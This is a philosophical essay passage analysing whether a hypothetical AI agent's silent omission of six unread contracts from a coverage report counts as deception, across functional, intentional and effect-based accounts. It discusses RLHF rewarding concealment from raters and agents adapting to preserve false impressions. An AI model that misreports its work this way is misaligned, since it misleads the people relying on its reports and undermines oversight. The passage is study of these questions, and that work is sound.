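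RLHF can then give this innocent habit a new function. In the worked example, RLHF tripled the rate of silence, so a third of the silent reports would have occurred anyway. Because a trait can change its function, the theory of recent selection avoids the strange conclusion that only the other two thirds are deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte give the example of feathers, which regulated body temperature before they were used for flight. The agent's silence might similarly have started as an imitation of human lists and then persisted because raters believed it, in which case the whole habit now has the function of misleading.

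When the habit began matters less on the other accounts. The habit now contributes to someone's goals in the same way whether it came from pretraining or from RLHF. The represented-aim account depends on what the model represents now, and a model can copy a dishonest author's silence without copying the author's intention.

### A new audience

Once deployed, the agent writes for people who never scored it in training. In Krstić's account, a function to mislead is not tied to a particular victim, as with the snake that fools harmless animals, but it does depend on context. Playing dead can have this function when an animal is fighting for survival but not when an actor does it on stage.

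The implications for the agent depend on how we describe the context. If the context is reporting on unfinished work to someone who can't see the log, the manager is in the same position as the raters. If the context is competing for a score, the function ended with training, so no report to a customer can be deceptive. The snake example supports the first, broader description, because the harmless animals, like customers, had no part in shaping the behaviour.

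If the manager locked the six files herself, she knows that the agent couldn't read them, so its silence does not mislead her. On the functional account, the silence still has the function of misleading but fails to perform it, like a lie that nobody believes. Now suppose another customer keeps her own record of coverage and asks only for the names of contracts that contain the clause. She and the agent's developers both understand that such a list is not a statement about coverage. This case is closer to that of an actor on stage, and the silence arguably does not have the function of misleading.

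If every customer were like these two, the agent's silence would be vestigial, like an ostrich's wings or a cavefish's eyes. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, object that selected-effect theories can credit such organs with functions they have lost. To fix this, the philosopher Paul Griffiths proposed that a trait must have contributed to its own survival during the last period in which it would have started to regress if it were useless. But a model's habit cannot regress while the weights stay fixed, so by this test the silence would never lose its function. Retraining on live use, as Cursor does with its coding model, could remove the function. If customers rewarded short answers, the silence would persist because it saves them time.

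On the goal-contribution account, by contrast, the verdict can change from one customer to the next. The silence helps the customer who wants only names and harms a manager who relies on the list, even if the agent writes to both on the same day. On the represented-aim account, the verdict also depends on the particular exchange. If an agent has read the message "I locked those six files", it can hardly be leaving the files out to make the sender think it read them.

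### Whether the dependence on history is a defect

*What really lives in the swamp?* turns Davidson's story into a blind trial. One neuroscience laboratory receives Davidson and another receives Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both could explain their subject's memory or navigation equally well. Experiments that disable part of a brain rely on the same reasoning. If the animal still performs a task just as well and in the same way, the disabled part was probably not contributing. Selection history therefore seems to contribute nothing to this kind of explanation. Two safety teams that received the agent and its twin would measure the same rate of omission, find the same mechanism and apply the same fix.

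Some defenders answer that imaginary creatures are irrelevant. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes the philosopher David Papineau's comparison with chemistry, in which an imaginary liquid that behaves like water does not disprove that water is H2O. *Functions and mental representation* replies that genetic engineers could produce human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection in the required sense. This reply is stronger for AI, because a developer could edit a model to drop notes about gaps simply to shorten its reports. The model might then behave exactly like the contract agent even though no rater was ever misled.

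Millikan's own defence would still apply if Swampman were real. She argues that science studies groups whose members are alike for a reason, so we can learn about the rest by examining a few. Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence and has no such connection to other people. Similarly, the contract agent's history gives us reason to expect that other models trained on the same scores will also become silent, and that the next model will disclose more if raters receive the log. We can't infer anything about other models from the twin's silence.

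Critics can accept these predictions and still ask why we should call the history a purpose. Defenders answer that explaining something by its purpose means saying why it is there. Tugby, in *Teleology*, prefers a goal-contribution theory but agrees that selected functions help explain why the things that have them exist. *What really lives in the swamp?* is also compatible with this answer, since it grants that history is relevant to how an organism came to be organised as it is. The twin's silence has no explanation of this kind because it arose by coincidence.

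García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that William Harvey identified the heart's function two centuries before Darwin described natural selection. A defender can reply that Harvey discovered what hearts do, which later turned out to be why animals have them. Similarly, a manager who knows nothing about the raters could discover that clean lists mislead her, but she would need the training history to know whether the agent writes such lists because they mislead.

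*Teleosemantics & Swampman* presents a choice between two views, each with an unwelcome consequence. If history is required, Swampman's thoughts lack meaning, at least at first. If the right structure is enough, gas particles that drift into the shape "1+1=2" mean something. For the contract agent, the choice depends on what someone wants the purpose to explain. A developer who wants to know why the omission arose, and how to avoid it in the next model, needs the history. A manager deciding whether to trust tomorrow's list doesn't need it, because the agent and its twin would write the same list.

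## The case that the model must represent and pursue the false impression

On the represented-aim account, the omission is purposive only if the agent has that purpose while writing its list. It must leave out the six contracts because it expects the omission to give the manager a false impression. Training may explain how the agent came to do this, but no training history can substitute for it.

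### An intention to mislead

The account comes from the usual philosophical definition of deception. In the traditional version, which James Edwin Mahon gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Requiring intention rules out honest mistakes, such as Mele's mistake about his son's keys.

Carson's version is slightly looser. The deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her on Carson's version. Similarly, if an agent has lost track of which files it opened but arranges its list to reassure the manager anyway, it deceives her on Carson's version but not on the traditional one.

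Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published a classification in 1977 that makes room for omissions. They distinguished causing a change in someone's beliefs (commission) from allowing it (omission), and false beliefs gained or kept from true beliefs lost or never gained. Applied to the contracts, this gives eight cases:

| Effect on the manager | The agent causes it | The agent allows it |
|---|---|---|
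| She gains a false belief | It hands her a clean list, and she concludes that it checked all 40 | A colleague wrongly tells her the job is finished, and the agent doesn't correct him |
| She keeps a false belief | She is about to check the log, and the clean list reassures her | It can see that she is wrong about coverage and says nothing |
| She loses a true belief | It deletes her reminder about the six files, and she forgets them | It watches the reminder expire |
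| She never gains a true belief | It hides the log | It doesn't mention the six files to a manager who never thinks about coverage |

The list of 34 ticks belongs in the top left cell because, although the agent leaves something out, it also gives the manager the list from which she draws her conclusion. So if an unflagged omission of this kind is deception, it is deception by commission in Chisholm and Feehan's sense. Mahon's definition, which requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence for the false belief, would also cover the list, but probably not the uncorrected colleague. He doubts that the bottom two rows are deception at all, since keeping people ignorant is not the same as making them mistaken. Carson also distinguishes deceiving from withholding information.

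Chisholm and Feehan thought that people could deceive unintentionally, so their classification supports the represented-aim account only if someone adds "intentionally" to every cell. Philosophers who do add it can still take silence seriously. According to *Lying and Omissions*, saying nothing may even be a lie when people can interpret it as a communication. If the manager and the agent had agreed that a list without a note means full coverage, the agent would be telling her that it had checked everything by leaving out the note.

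Some AI researchers also require intention in their definitions of deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a psychological definition of human deception to language models, defining deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

### What the agent would have to represent

Applied to the contract agent, the requirement has three parts:

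1. The agent registers that six contracts are unread.
2. It represents what the manager will believe if the list doesn't mention them.
3. It leaves them out because she will believe this.

An agent that misses the gap misleads its reader by mistake, and it can miss the gap even when it has the evidence, as the model that certified a defective proof may have done.

Another agent might register that it left files unopened but not represent the reader, if it had only learned in training to omit the sentence about coverage in such cases.

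The hardest case is an agent that notices the gap, foresees the manager's mistake and leaves out the note for some other reason, such as a one-page limit. Her false belief is then a foreseen side effect. Lawyers sometimes count near-certain side effects as indirectly intended, but on the represented-aim account the omission is purposive only if producing the false belief is part of the reason for it. The agent may still be careless or indifferent.

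*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly distinguishes strategic from reflexive deception, and points out that the difference depends on the deceiver's beliefs. To apply this distinction to the list of ticks, we need to know why the agent left the note out.

### Guaranteeing the false belief

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without relying on a theory of consciousness. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start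 the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

In the formal version, π is the agent's policy (what it does in each situation), π̂ is an alternative, U is the agent's utility and Y is a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

expected U under π ≤ expected U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. This last condition keeps side effects out. The definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, so an agent can intend to mislead one manager and not another.

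For the contract agent, π is to stay silent about gaps and π̂ is to disclose them. In the earlier worked example, raters gave the silent report 0.8 and the honest one 0.5. In one version, brevity accounted for 0.1 of the difference and concealment for 0.2. Now suppose the agent itself values the outcomes in these proportions, because it wants the manager to think the job is complete and also wants to save her reading time.

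| What is guaranteed | Value of the honest report to the agent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The manager spends no extra time reading | 0.6 |
| She believes the agent checked all 40 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The honest report becomes as good as the silent one only when the saved time and the manager's false belief are both guaranteed, so the agent intends both. Ward and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice gives to charity to help others, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, but would keep her money if she got only one of these. If brevity were worth the whole 0.3, guaranteeing the saved time would be enough to make the two reports equally good, and the manager's false belief would be a side effect, like the destroyed car.

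To run the test, a researcher has to make the manager's false belief certain. The agent might learn that its own report goes into an archive and that the manager reads only a dashboard, which shows "40 of 40 checked" whatever the agent writes. An agent that left out the note only to produce the false belief now has nothing to gain by leaving it out, while one that did so to save words or out of habit will probably leave it out again.

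The opposite test makes the false belief impossible, as with the manager who locked the six files herself and told the agent so. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence. If the agent still said nothing to her, that would therefore suggest a habit, but it would not prove that the agent is silent for the same reason with a manager who doesn't know about the locked files.

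In both tests, an agent with no reason to stay silent may also have no reason to speak, because the two reports may be equally good for it. It could then hand in either. Ward and colleagues also define intention by observable behaviour, so that an agent intends an outcome if it changes what it does when someone fixes that outcome. They prove that this agrees with the definition based on the agent's beliefs and utility, but only if the agent always does the best thing available and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. An agent that resolved ties in favour of silence would look like one that stays silent out of habit.

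This kind of test can also suggest an intention that the model may not have. When a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it translated them. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was assured. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, or that naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The message about the dashboard has the same weakness, because the mention of coverage might by itself remind the agent to write a note. A control message would have to mention coverage without settling what the manager believes.

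*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that changing a model's context easily changes its beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A researcher may therefore struggle to tell whether the agent believes in the dashboard, is playing along, or has a new incentive to mislead.

### Deception in a game

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) builds on the definition of intention to define deception. In this account, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. The manager believes that the agent checked all 40 contracts if she acts as she would after seeing a complete log, and would have acted differently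 after seeing the gaps.

Their example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can defend or retreat, and an attacker then decides whether to attack, which pays off only against a weak defender. Avoiding attack is worth 2 to the defender, and acting according to type (retreating, if weak) is worth 1. The attacker's best response is to attack only a defender that retreats, so a weak defender gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. If it were certain that no attack would come, it would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, and it deceives the attacker about its strength.

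This definition requires less than the represented-aim account. The deceiver must intend the other's decision but need not intend the false belief behind it. Suppose the contract agent has learned that managers sign off clean lists, but does not represent why. It hands in a clean list to get the signature. The manager falsely believes that the agent checked everything, and the agent does not believe this. It therefore meets all three conditions for deceiving her without ever representing what she believes. A stricter version could require the agent to intend the false belief as well. The agent would then have to represent that belief, since Ward and colleagues hold that agents intend only what they foresee. In one of their examples, a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He has not killed his uncle intentionally, because he thought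 the pedestrian was someone else.

### Coin flips and misleading scripts

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that researchers often infer an intention from behaviour that a much simpler mechanism could produce. He imagines a system in which one coin flip determines whether it says it will trade on insider information, and another determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of the runs, it says that it will trade and will not admit it. A researcher who judged only by results would call those runs deceitful, even though the two coin flips are independent. Weighting the coins would make this combination more frequent but no more intentional.

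A contract agent could choose at random whether to open the last six files and, independently, whether to mention its coverage. A lower probability of mentioning coverage would then account for the rise in silence after RLHF.

Shkolnikov calls an output "deceit" only if it misrepresents what the system knows and the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. He names four errors that lead researchers to attribute deceit to systems too easily.

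He calls one of them deferred commitment, which is treating a later explanation as evidence of an earlier reason. Suppose the manager asks why six contracts are missing from the list, and the agent replies that it didn't want to alarm her. The agent generates this answer from text that now includes her question, so the answer may be a rationalisation that played no part in writing the list. The same caution applies to the admissions Greenblatt describes.

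Selection misattribution means mistaking a chance result for evidence of a preference. Language models usually pick each word at random according to the probabilities they have calculated. Before RLHF, the agent in the worked example gave disclosure a 70% probability and silence 30%, so it was silent in three runs out of ten even though it ranked disclosure higher.

Even a stable preference for silence may have nothing to do with misleading anyone. Shkolnikov uses the term "utility misattribution" for the mistake of assuming that it does. The remedy is to compare cases where a false impression would benefit the model with cases where it would not. He criticises *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* for inferring a hidden intention from lopsided errors on logic puzzles, because such errors could come from ordinary limits on what a model can do, and the paper does not show that misleading the user would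 benefit the model.

The remaining error, emergence misattribution, is to assume that a model devised a deceptive strategy when its prompt or training supplied it. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person told to read a misleading script aloud when a particular situation arises. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. If raters' choices taught the contract agent to omit notes, carrying out that strategy does not make it the agent's own. Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and he thinks no experiment has yet established it from deceptive behaviour. His own experiments found that a recipient's knowledge affected two models' preference for concealment, but they do not show where the strategy came from.

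The script example mixes the question of who wrote the script with the question of whether the reader pursues the false impression. Someone who reads the script without knowing that it is false is an innocent messenger, but someone who knows, and reads it to fool the listener, is an accomplice, even though somebody else wrote the script in both cases. The represented-aim account is about the second question. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside the system, so a system could be deceitful without having agency in his sense.

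Shkolnikov's standard for ownership is also hard to apply evenly. He argues that a model's training and inputs already explain its behaviour, so the behaviour is not evidence that the model has a further objective of its own. But genes and upbringing explain much of human behaviour, and people still have aims of their own. He says that bacteria and Venus flytraps can show agency because the environment does not fully specify their internal state. Natural selection gave them their objectives, however, and it is unclear why those objectives should count as their own if objectives from training can't count as the model's.

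### What the account explains

A game-playing agent that Ward and colleagues discuss perhaps best illustrates why habits and aims need separate treatment. In *CoinRun*, a simple video game, the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In one training version, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The trained agent ran to the end, and still did so when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. By the behavioural test, it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was.

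On the selected-effect theory, the first agent's running plausibly has the function of getting coins, because getting them earned the reward. So a behaviour can have a function that the agent does not pursue, and the contract agent's silence could be another example. Using "purposive" for both the function and the pursuit would obscure a distinction that made a visible difference in the game.

The account also predicts how an agent will adapt. If developers require a note about coverage, an agent that omits things out of habit may fill it in accurately. An agent pursuing the false impression has a reason to look for another way to create it, such as writing a note so vague that the manager learns nothing. GPT-4 adapted in this way when Ward and colleagues told it to make a user say "banana". When the user suggested an apple, it hinted at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. When the researchers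 said that the user would have to say "monkey" first, it steered towards "monkey". GPT-4 got this goal from its prompt, so the example illustrates pursuit but doesn't show that training on raters' choices produces it.

Supporters can add an argument about blame. People react differently to someone who wanted to mislead them than to someone who misled them through sloppy habits. If nothing in the agent aimed at the manager's mistake, her complaint is with the developers who rewarded clean lists without checking the logs, or with the company that sold her the agent. Calling the agent a deceiver could draw attention away from those developers or that company.

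Critics may worry that a strict definition of deceit would let developers say that no deception took place, but negligence doesn't require deception, and risk can be managed without settling what counts as deceit. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) classifies research on deceptive systems by what a system could do, regardless of what its makers intend. The paper's deceptive game character relied on misdirection instead of invented facts in 95.8% of its successes, so checking its statements for falsehoods would have caught very little. That problem is equally serious whether or not the character represented anyone's beliefs.

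### Fireflies, self-deception and ordinary human silence

The *Photuris* firefly remains an awkward case for this account. Supporters can answer that "deception" has a biological sense and a psychological one, and that only the psychological sense requires an intention. This answer is consistent, but it makes the word less useful for settling the dispute about AI, because someone would still have to show that a language model's omissions are like human deception rather than the firefly's.

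Self-deception raises a deeper problem because it occurs in humans. As Krstić (2025) explains in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, people who intentionally deceived themselves would have to believe a claim as victims and disbelieve it as deceivers. They would also have to know their plan to carry it out, but they couldn't fall for it if they knew it. The philosopher Donald Davidson and others reply that one part of a divided mind can deceive another. Krstić objects that the self would then not be deceiving itself. Another reply spreads the deception over time: someone deliberately writes down the wrong time for a boring meeting, forgets doing so, and later misses it. Krstić accepts that this is possible but says the puzzle for philosophers is how people fool themselves here and now. He prefers a functional analysis, which doesn't require intention.

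The reply about time applies quite literally to AI agents. Suppose an agent works on the contracts over several sessions and passes only written notes from one to the next. In the first session it writes "contracts done", leaving out the six. In the last session it reads the note and tells the manager in good faith that it checked all 40. On the represented-aim account, the final report is an honest mistake, and the omission was purposive only if the agent wrote the first note to mislead the later session or the manager. The account can handle this case, but only if we examine each session separately.

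Perhaps the most damaging objection is that human omissions may not meet the standard either. An employee who has left bad news out of her weekly report for years doesn't usually think about her manager's beliefs each time she writes it. Supporters can reply that an intention need not be a conscious thought, and that the test is whether she would still leave the news out if she knew that her manager had already heard it, or that he would remain ignorant whatever she wrote. If knowing either would change what she wrote, her silence depended on his ignorance.

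This reply accounts for many human cases, but it lowers the standard for AI, because an agent could pass the same test without any inner sentence about the manager. The dispute is then about how much representation is enough.

### Signs, learning and goals

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a standard for action that many animals can meet. According to Butlin's (2022) summary in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, a behaviour is an action if some inner state of the system is correlated with a feature of the environment and the system learns, partly because of that correlation, to produce the behaviour when it is in that state. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system is in the state correlated with red pellets. That state then causes pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske was willing to call it a belief that red pellets are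 present.

An agent that has learned to be silent only when a job is unfinished might meet this standard. Some internal state would correlate with unopened files, and training would have connected that state to silence because silence was rewarded when files had been left unopened. The state would then cause silence because of what it indicates. An agent that ends every job with the same clean list has not learned this connection.

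But the state indicates unread contracts, not the manager's beliefs. Dretske's route could give the agent a sign of what its reader knows only if the reader's knowledge varied in training. If some raters had the log, and only those without it rewarded silence, the agent could learn to respond to a sign of the rater's ignorance. If no rater had the log, there was no such difference for the agent to learn from. The agent might still represent its reader's beliefs, having learned about people from human texts, but these rewards would not have made its silence depend on those beliefs.

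Butlin thinks Dretske's standard is too low, because AlexNet meets it. This network learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, and certain patterns of activity in it cause the output "panda" because they correlate with pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its training was supervised, meaning that it received the correct answer after each attempt, and its answers didn't affect which picture came next.

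In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its actions affect what it encounters afterwards. It therefore has to learn which actions lead to rewards later on. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and moves that estimate in the direction of

R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that opening an index gives the contract agent no immediate reward but makes the files easier to find. With R = 0, γ = 0.9, a value of 1 for the next step and a current estimate of 0.2, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the agent raises its estimate for opening the index even though opening it has never earned a reward directly.

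Butlin concludes that a system is an agent, and has goals, if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that was sensitive to their consequences. Freezing the weights after training does not remove the goals, since the same process still explains the outputs. On Butlin's view, a system that learned to copy an agent's behaviour by supervised imitation has no goals, so the student model that only imitated the contract agent's lists would have none, even if it wrote the same lists.

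Whether RLHF with single answers produces an agent by Butlin's criterion depends on what counts as an output. If a whole answer is one output, the model receives a request, answers and gets a score, and its answer doesn't affect the next request. Researchers call this a bandit problem, and Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. If each word is an output, every word becomes part of the input for the next, and training can favour an early word because it leads to a better answer. Butlin says that to be an agent, a language model would need outputs that affect its later inputs and a way to evaluate whole sequences. RLHF seems to provide both when each word is an output, but the only environment that the model influences in this way is its own unfinished answer.

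The contract agent has a better claim to having a goal under Butlin's criterion if developers trained it on complete jobs. Opening a file would then have changed what it saw next, and its final score would have depended on everything it had done. Even so, its goal under that criterion is to obtain reward, and the manager's false belief need not be part of that goal. Butlin also warns that his account does not describe having a goal in mind. An agent in his sense could fail all three conditions for purposive silence.

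Other writers dispute inferring goals from the training method. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* argues that whether RLHF makes a model think more like an agent is an empirical question that the algorithm's name cannot settle, and that a model with only pretraining might also seek power. Butlin's argument relies on how feedback works rather than on the name, but it still infers goals from a type of training. In a later abstract on PhilPeople, he says it is not obvious that systems built around language models are agents at all, since they choose their outputs by querying the model.

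### Wants as patterns in behaviour

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view does not require a particular inner state or history. Very simple creatures may qualify, and they need not be conscious. On this view, the contract agent wants the manager to think that the job is complete if attributing that want to it explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

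A single list with 34 ticks can't show whether the agent wants to mislead its manager, because a habit of always ending with a clean list explains the ticks at least as well. The desire to mislead begins to explain something when the agent writes a note for a manager who has the log, omits it for one who doesn't, and uses vaguer wording when a template requires a note. A rule that covered all these cases without mentioning the manager's beliefs would soon become longer than the hypothesis that the agent wants to mislead her.

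The formal work on intention similarly makes it partly a matter of degree. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural definition can attribute intentions to any system that adapts when conditions change, which covers a very broad range of systems. They consider the attribution more appropriate the better the system fits the model of a rational agent. An agent that adapts in some situations and repeats itself in others may therefore fall between having intentions and lacking them.

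Interpretationism treats the contract agent and its twin made by chance alike, because they behave alike in every situation. It also treats a student model the same way if the model's imitation extends to unfamiliar cases. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* applies a more demanding standard, which considers a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. The two standards could give different results for an agent that adapts its silence to each reader through a huge collection of separate habits. An interpretationist could say that the agent wants to mislead readers if no simpler description predicts its behavior. Someone who requires an internal representation of the reader's belief would have to examine the model's internals before saying so.

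## Accounts that place no purpose in the model

Someone who doubts that a language model can want anything may still object to the list of 34 ticks. They could call the agent indifferent to whether its list gives a true picture. They could judge the list by its effect on the manager's beliefs, regardless of where it came from. Or they could attribute the purpose to the people who trained and sold the agent.

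### Indifference to the truth

Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter might not mislead anyone about the facts, but always tries to mislead them about his "enterprise", meaning what he is up to. For example, an employee who hasn't opened any of the contracts might tell a meeting that they "look fine". He may happen to be right, but he is pretending to report on the contracts when he only wants to sound diligent.

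The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this idea to chatbots. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that ChatGPT produces text that sounds good and is therefore bullshitting even when the text is true. They also distinguish two kinds of bullshit, which Liang and colleagues summarise as soft bullshit, which is merely indifferent to truth, and hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives. Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, because if it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, its design directs them at sounding human.

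Only soft bullshit places no purpose in the model. The case for hard bullshit is more tentative and relies partly on the idea that developers shaped ChatGPT through something like artificial selection, which can give a thing functions. This part of the case repeats the argument from selection. The case for hard bullshit also concerns a false impression of what kind of speaker ChatGPT is, rather than of how many contracts someone has read.

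The argument that AI output is soft bullshit fits a chatbot better than the contract agent. Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that nothing in the process checks whether a chatbot's text is true. But the contract agent opens files, and if developers scored its verdicts against an answer key, its reward depended partly on getting them right. Training could then have made it accurate about risky clauses but unreliable about coverage, which nobody scored. Anyone who calls the agent indifferent to the truth therefore needs to specify which facts they mean.

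Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that "bullshitting", like "hallucination", is a metaphor taken from human minds, and that neither term helps us understand why chatbots make factual mistakes. "Bullshitting" is useful for describing omissions only if indifference can be tested.

### An indifferent reward and a model that tracks the gap

DeVilling attributes the indifference to the reward. On this account, speech is bullshit when its confidence depends on the benefits of impressing an audience rather than on evidence. DeVilling argues that RLHF fits this description because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. The "polite liar" of the title therefore has no intention to deceive, and the result is "bullshit without bullshitter". In one example, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm, then agreed and apologised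 when the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data.

DeVilling proposes a ratio for judging such answers without attributing any aim to the model:

Φ = expected confidence / expected support from evidence

A ratio near 1 means the confidence fits the evidence, and a much higher one means the answer claims more than the evidence supports. As a rough illustration, a list that presents all 40 contracts as checked when there is evidence for only 34 has a ratio of 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Adding a note about the other six brings it back to 1. DeVilling admits that support from evidence is hard to measure in general, though here it can be measured from the agent's log. The ratio identifies the fault but does not show its cause, since it would be 1.18 whether raters were fooled or simply liked short reports.

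Training can make a model's omissions depend on what it did, even if the reward doesn't. Suppose an agent starts out honest. It writes "I opened all 40 files" when it has, and lists the unread files when it hasn't. Raters who can't see the log mark down the lists but neither reward nor penalize the other sentence, so training removes only the lists. The trained agent is then silent about coverage only when it has left files unread, although the scores never depended on which files it had opened.

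Unlike DeVilling, Liang and colleagues treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They look at a system's "effective intent" (the outcomes it prioritises) and its "effective belief" (how it internally represents reality). Their Bullshit Index tests for indifference to truth by comparing a system's beliefs with its claims, but it can't show which outcome the system prioritises.

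We can apply the index to the contracts. Suppose the agent finishes half its jobs, always knows which ones, and never mentions a gap that isn't there. If we count every clean list as a claim that the job is complete, an agent that always discloses its gaps scores 0. The agent in the worked example hides 30% of its gaps before RLHF and 90% after, so its score rises from 0.27 to 0.77. On this measure, training made the agent much more indifferent.

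The result is different for the agent that writes "I opened all 40 files" when that is true and otherwise says nothing about coverage. If silence counts as making no claim, the agent's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and it scores 0, like a completely sincere speaker. If silence counts as a claim of completeness, because the manager reads it that way, the agent makes the same claim every time, so the correlation can't be calculated.

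The text such an agent produces depends on the facts, so in that sense the agent is not indifferent to them. But it can detect a gap without having any view of what the manager will believe.

Defenders of the indifference account can therefore still say that the agent has no aim concerning the manager's beliefs, but they can't support this by showing that it ignores the facts when it writes reports, because it doesn't. They would need evidence that nothing in the agent is directed at her beliefs.

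### Deception defined by its effects

Defining deception by its effects avoids the question of what the agent cares about. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes deceptive behaviour as actions or outputs that reliably mislead others. This covers the list of 34 ticks, but it also covers an agent that repeatedly misses six contracts because of a faulty shared drive. The document lists an inaccurate model of the world among the causes of deceptive output, so its definition does not separate deception from error.

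Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". They say this does not require an AI system to have literal beliefs or goals. The false beliefs must form a regular pattern, and the pattern must come from optimising for something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing users. The faulty drive does not meet the second condition, but silence that training reinforced because it fooled raters meets both.

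Silence that spread because raters liked short reports is harder to classify, because Park and colleagues word their condition in several ways that give different answers. In one version, the false beliefs must be a means to an outcome other than the truth. Short reports would have scored just as well if they had misled nobody, so the false beliefs were not a means to anything and the silence is not deceptive. In another version, the pattern only has to result from optimising for an outcome other than the truth. A preference for brevity would satisfy that, so the silence is deceptive.

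Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception without the reference to pursuit. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move readers' beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. The definition does not mention the mental states of the model, its developers or its users because, Tarsney argues, a system that can persuade people to do harmful things is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". True statements can also deceive, as when a carmaker advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation.

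Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent checked all 40 contracts. Reading the log would lower this to zero. As calculated earlier, a clean list raises it to 77% if she knows how often the agent hid its gaps before RLHF, and to 53% if she knows how often it hides them afterwards. Both figures are further from zero than 50% is, so the list deceives her about coverage, though only slightly in the second case. Tarsney's account allows a single report to deceive about one question and inform about another, and the same list may give her more accurate beliefs about which of the 34 contracts contain the risky clause.

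The definition needs an adjustment before it fits this case. By "available" information, Tarsney means information available to humanity as a whole, such as records on the public internet. The agent's log is private, so everything publicly available would tell the manager nothing about the six contracts. If we also count the company's own records, the definitions give these results:

| Definition of deception | Silence fooled the raters | Raters liked short reports | A faulty drive hid six contracts |
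|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably misleads others | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive if the fault recurs |
| Park and colleagues, false beliefs as a means | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Park and colleagues, false beliefs as a result of optimising | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Tarsney | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |

Park and colleagues can exclude the faulty drive only because they ask what the system was optimised for. Tarsney thinks their definition arguably attributes intentions to AI systems, while noting that they don't insist on a literal reading. But their condition can imply a purpose even without intentions. If false beliefs must be a means to the outcome, they have to help explain why the silence spread, which is close to saying that its function is to mislead. The looser version requires optimisation towards some outcome, which need not involve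 misleading anyone.

A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), describes systems that induce false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes", which is a more demanding condition. An agent with fixed weights earns no further reward when the manager believes its list, so it is unclear what benefit the agent secures.

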